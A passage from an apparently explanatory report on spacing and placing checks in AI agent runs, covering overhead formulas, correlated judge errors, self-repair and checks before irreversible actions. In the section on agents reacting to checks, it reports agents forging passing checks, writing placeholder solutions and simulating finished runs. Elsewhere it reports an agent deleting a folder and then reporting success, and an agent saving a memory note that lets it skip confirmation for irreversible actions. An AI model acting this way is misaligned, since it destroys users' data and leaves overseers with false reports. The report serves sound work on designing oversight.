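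False alarms make the agent redo correct work. With rollback, a false-reject rate of a multiplies the total work by about 1/(1 − a) whatever the interval between checks, so a rate of 5% adds about 5%. False alarms are a greater burden when a person has to review each one. In 400 five-step segments, the fallible check raises about 62 alarms, of which 17 are false. If a better agent lowers e from 3% to 0.3%, the same check raises about 24 alarms, of which 20 are false. A person who finds nothing wrong four times out of five will probably start to approve work without reading it, so the check may need a lower false-reject rate as the agent improves.

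### How precise the estimates have to be

Designers don't need exact values of e and c to space checks sensibly. At the best interval, the overhead per step, c/k + ek, is 2√(ce). If the interval is wrong by a factor r, the overhead becomes √(ce) × (r + 1/r), so it rises by a factor of

(r + 1/r)/2.

Because the interval between checks depends on the square root of e, an estimate of e that is off by a factor of four makes the interval off by only a factor of two.

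| Estimate of e wrong by a factor of | Interval wrong by a factor of | Increase in overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 3 | 67% |

The same table applies to c. The increase affects only the overhead, so a 25% increase is less than two steps of work in the twenty-step run. Ten first errors are enough to estimate e to within a factor of about two, if they come from a fair sample of tasks. Labelling hundreds of runs to refine the interval is therefore a waste of effort.

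Residual error is much more sensitive, because it is roughly proportional to the share of errors that the check misses. Suppose a designer measures d = 95% on planted errors, but the check catches only 80% of natural ones. With a check after every fifth step, the residual error is then almost four times as high as the designer expects, and nothing in the run would show this.

Estimating d takes far more data than estimating e. If a check catches 80 of 100 errors, its true detection rate could be between about 71% and 87%, which corresponds to a residual error between 9% and 18%. An agent with e = 3% needs about 220 unchecked twenty-step runs to produce 100 natural first errors, and someone has to identify all of those errors.

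Measuring the residual error directly is often easier because it requires no estimate of d. If a person examines 100 finished runs that passed every check and finds 13 wrong, the residual error is probably between 8% and 21%. Those 13 runs also contain natural errors that the checks missed, so they are the best available test for the next version of the checks.

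## What the cases share, and where the older models stop fitting agents

In every case, a check is worth doing if it is likely enough to find an error and finding it prevents enough damage. Checks still go in different places from case to case, because errors arise differently and a rejection has different consequences.

| Case | How errors arise | What the check covers | After a rejection | Where checks go |
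|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production line | Each stage spoils a known share of items | All defects in the item so far | Scrap or repair | After error-prone stages, before expensive ones |
| Long computation | Random faults at a constant rate | The current state | Return to the last good copy | Even intervals |
| Towers of Hanoi | The model's own slips, a few of them shared | Several answers to the same move | Draw more answers | Every move |
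| Financial report (Singh and Pawar) | Planted after the first agent | Figures, against reference values | The next agent gets the correct figure | Every handoff |
| Sherlock (Ro and colleagues) | Planted at each step in turn | One step's output | Replace it and redo what followed | Last step, first step, then steps with many inputs |
| Coding agent | The agent's own mistakes | A proposed action | Choose among alternatives | The few steps with low scores |

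The older models also make assumptions that suit metal parts or computer memory better than agents.

### Mistakes that come in clusters

The interval formula gives every step the same chance of error. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. One mistake probably makes the next more likely, but some of the increase may come from difficult stretches where several steps fail for the same reason.

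If the chance that a step is wrong depends only on the step before it, wrong steps come in bursts that average 1/(1 − 0.404) ≈ 1.7 steps in software work and 2.4 in terminal work. These bursts hardly affect the spacing of checks, because a rollback removes the whole burst.

The kind of mistake matters more for placement. Setup faults, such as assuming that a tool is installed, cluster early in the run. Finishing faults, such as declaring the task done too soon, are more common late in the run, so this pattern favours checks near both ends. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake and went wrong gradually. A check that looks only for an error in the latest segment could accept every segment of such a run, so some checks should compare overall progress with the original task.

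### Mistakes that agents repair themselves

A cracked part stays cracked until somebody removes it, but an agent may fix its own mistake a few steps later. A check that rejects the work before then causes an unnecessary rollback.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents worked with desktop programs or websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers reviewed every mark. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

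Suppose the agent in the twenty-step run fixed half of its mistakes almost immediately and with no extra work. Lasting mistakes would then arise in 1.5% of steps. The best interval between checks would grow from about five steps to nearly eight, so three checks would be enough instead of four.

Rahman and colleagues are less optimistic. They found that agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, but they define errors and recovery differently. They count a step as an error only if it leads away from every path that could still solve the task, and a recovery only if the agent then solves it. Duan, Jia and colleagues count any repair of a local error. In their runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Easy tasks probably explain part of the difference, but repairing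 only some errors doesn't seem to help much.

Agents recover mainly when something outside them exposes the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The software agents' own reasoning missed 76% of mistakes, but failing tests exposed many of them. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but got less useful feedback, and solved only 19% of the tasks in which they had made one. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, similarly found that most agents eventually recovered after explicit error messages but forgot details they had read earlier when no message reminded them.

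Agents can also produce the signal themselves by testing their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents almost always tested their finished solutions. When a test reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time on average. But the tests caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those, so only about 30% of wrong solutions were corrected.

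Whether an agent corrects a claim also depends on where the claim seems to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic, in twelve model-task combinations of 30 problems each. In ten of the twelve, the most effective of these labels made the model explicitly reject the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Neither repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning nor telling the model to distrust its earlier thoughts helped much.

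The relabelling did not significantly change the final answers, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Relabelling would therefore matter most when someone else uses the intermediate results. An agent that has written 96 into a shared file may finish its own calculation correctly and leave the wrong number for the next agent. The method also requires someone to find the wrong claim first. Several of the tested models are now old, and one reasoning model in a small extra test rejected every wrong claim without relabelling.

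This evidence weakens the case for early checks when a test or an error message will soon expose a mistake, so the harness can wait two or three steps before intervening. Silent errors still need early checks. Duan, Jia and colleagues trained a system to predict, from at most five recent steps, whether an agent would repair an error. It identified between 59% and 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test whether acting on those warnings improved results.

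### Checkers that share the worker's blind spots

A factory inspector's mistakes usually have different causes from the machine's, but a language model checking another model's work may well make the same mistake as the model it is checking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one large collection, compared with 33% by chance. As judges, models overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company. *Verification Mirage* found that models also tend to accept their own wrong answers.

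Two checkers may also miss the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the paper calculates the equivalent number of independent judges as

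n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three judges therefore provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But a majority vote of eleven judges from both groups was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the small models were much less accurate.

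The twenty-step run shows what such a correlation would do to repeated checks. A check with d = 80% misses 20% of errors. If two checks missed errors independently, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, the share is

0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13%.

The second check then catches only 35% of the errors that got past the first. The table applies this to checks after every fifth step, assuming false rejects are still independent.

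| Checks after every fifth step | Expected work | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4 | 12.7% |
| Two, independent | 35.1 | 2.9% |
| Two, with correlated misses | 34.5 | 8.9% |

When misses are correlated, the second check is worthwhile only if delivering wrong work is worse than taking about 160 extra steps, compared with 67 when misses are uncorrelated. The correlation of 0.56 comes from judges comparing pairs of answers, so it may differ for checkers that read an agent's work.

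A different model may still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

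The same model can be a useful checker if it has different evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a checker that compares several attempts at a task, concentrates on the points where they disagree, and looks up sources or repeats calculations to settle them. It can still miss errors in claims that nobody examines or that the evidence can't settle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automatic judge.

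Shared blind spots hardly change how far apart the checks should be, but they often make a second check of the same kind a poor use of resources.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Rollback can't recall a sent message, a payment or a published file, so only a check before such an action can prevent the loss. Suppose an agent is about to take an irreversible action after k steps without a check. The work behind the action is wrong with probability e_k, and acting on wrong work causes a loss L, on top of the cost of redoing the steps. A check would detect the error with probability d, so on average it prevents a loss of e_k × d × L. It always costs c, and with probability (1 − e_k) × a it rejects correct work. If R is the cost of a false reject, the check belongs before the action when

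e_k × d × L > c + (1 − e_k) × a × R.

In the twenty-step run with the fallible check, five unchecked steps are wrong with probability 14.1%, and a false reject causes about 7 steps of repeated work. The right-hand side is 1.3, so the check is worthwhile if the loss exceeds about 12 steps. With only one unchecked step before the action, the loss must exceed about 46 steps. The invented email to a client did as much damage as losing 100 steps when it was wrong, so it justifies a check in both cases.

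Some checks use almost no resources. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are invalid and each wrongly rejected command wastes one step. The program is then worth using if an invalid command does more damage than losing about five steps. The parts that check only a command's syntax and whether the program it calls exists caught half of the errors and rejected no valid commands. They are almost always worth using, though a valid command can still delete the wrong folder.

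Dangerous actions are also hard to list in advance. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk, and a keyword search missed 77%. A harness could instead limit what an agent can reach, for example by blocking deletions outside its working folder. It could also copy files before deleting them or hold each email for a few minutes, making those actions reversible so that a later check would be enough.

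Leaving the agent to ask for confirmation is less reliable. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent not to ask before deleting one minor file, and the agent saved a note that the user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". A rule about irreversible actions should be part of the harness, where the agent can't rewrite it.

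### Agents that react to the check

Inspecting a part doesn't change how the machine makes the next one, but an agent reads the feedback and may respond to it in ways that inspection models leave out. As described earlier, coding agents solved fewer tasks when they knew a verifier would choose among their actions. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. The agents did this most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic check that could have exposed it.

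A false reject can lead an agent to damage correct work, whereas the interval models count only the time lost redoing the segment. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a correct result, then falsely blamed that result for a later problem. The agents had evidence for their work but no way to disprove the accusation. In one case, the agent was told that a website's security certificate had caused a fault. It recognised that removing the certificate's configuration would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs.

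If h is the chance that a false reject makes the agent ruin correct work, and the ruined work then causes the same loss L, the rule for irreversible actions becomes

[e_k × d − (1 − e_k) × a × h] × L > c + (1 − e_k) × a × R.

At h = 60%, the fallible check before an action that follows five unchecked steps is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 15 steps, instead of 12. After only one unchecked step, the expression in square brackets is negative, so the check does more harm than good however large the loss. This calculation uses the worst of the 14 models in a test designed to provoke the mistake, so ordinary checks are probably much less harmful. Even so, frequent checks with many false rejects can be dangerous, and rollback may be safer than telling an agent that its work is wrong. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, a gate in the harness reduced the damage by 74%.

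Feedback can also make an agent better during a run. In the study by Duan, Jia and colleagues, agents that had repaired one error later repaired 76.0% of errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. This gap may exist because some types are easier to repair. If agents do learn from the first repair, correcting an error early helps them repair later ones as well as saving work.

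Checks that an agent could learn to satisfy should run where it can't edit them, for example on a protected copy of the tests. A rejection should include the evidence for it, so that the agent can recognise when the rejection is wrong.

### Steps whose size the agent chooses

A production line has the same stages for every item, but an agent decides how much to do in one step. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on chains of maths problems, a single call to GPT-6 Astra could do the work of many steps. This used much less input text but was less reliable than working step by step.

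A check after every fifth step therefore covers a varying amount of work. Suppose an agent starts to do twice as much per step, with the same chance of error per unit of work. Each step is now about twice as likely to go wrong, and a check costs half as much compared with a step. The square-root rule gives

√((c/2) / (2e)) = ½ × √(c/e),

so the number of steps between checks halves and the amount of work between them stays the same. The interval should therefore be set in units of work, such as computing time or tokens. If larger steps also make the agent less reliable per unit of work, the checks should be even closer together.

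An agent can also leave out a step. In *ASIWorld*, agents kept track of long loops when they had an explicit progress counter, but tended to overlook small tasks that came after the loop. Checking each step the agent took won't reveal an omission. That requires comparing the finished work with the full list of requirements, which favours a check at the end.

### Early checks and late checks

The financial report experiment seems to show that checks belong early, while Sherlock put its first check on the last step and the coding agent benefited most from checks as it closed out its work. The experiments differ in several ways that affect the best position:

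- **Where errors arise.** Singh and Pawar planted every error after the first agent. Ro and colleagues planted errors at every step and measured the harm they did, not how often agents make them.
- **Whether agents can repair errors.** The later agents in the financial chain had no access to the company's filings. The coding agent could run tests, which gave it a chance to repair mistakes in the middle of the run but not after it had submitted its work.
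- **What the check can change.** The final check on the financial report had no way to correct it, while a check on Sherlock's last step could replace the answer.
- **What a check costs.** The program that compared figures made no model calls, so it could run at every handoff. Sherlock had to divide a limited budget among expensive checks.

Even Ro and colleagues don't recommend checking only at the end, because this misses the chance to correct errors early.

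Self-repair alone can reverse the best position for a check. In the three-stage process from the section on the financial report, 10 of 100 runs go wrong at stage 1, 5 others at stage 2 and 3 others at stage 3. A check catches 80% of errors from the latest stage, 30% of errors one stage older and 10% of errors two stages older. Suppose agents also repair half of the remaining errors during each later stage. The table gives the number of wrong final results that a single check prevents if every error it catches is corrected.

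| Check after | Agents never repair errors | Agents repair half at each later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | **8.0** | 2.0 |
| Stage 2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Stage 3 | 4.9 | **3.4** |

With self-repair, the agents would have fixed three quarters of the errors that a check after stage 1 catches, and the best place for the check moves to stage 3. The early check would still save the agents the work of those repairs, but the table doesn't count that saving.

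Early and late checks also suit different mistakes. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested checks that run while a model is still reasoning and take about 25 milliseconds each. They can find a local inconsistency, but not a misunderstood problem, a poor strategy or a false premise. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Quick checks at every step would probably miss many of these mistakes, so an agent's plan also needs a more thorough check before the agent acts on it.
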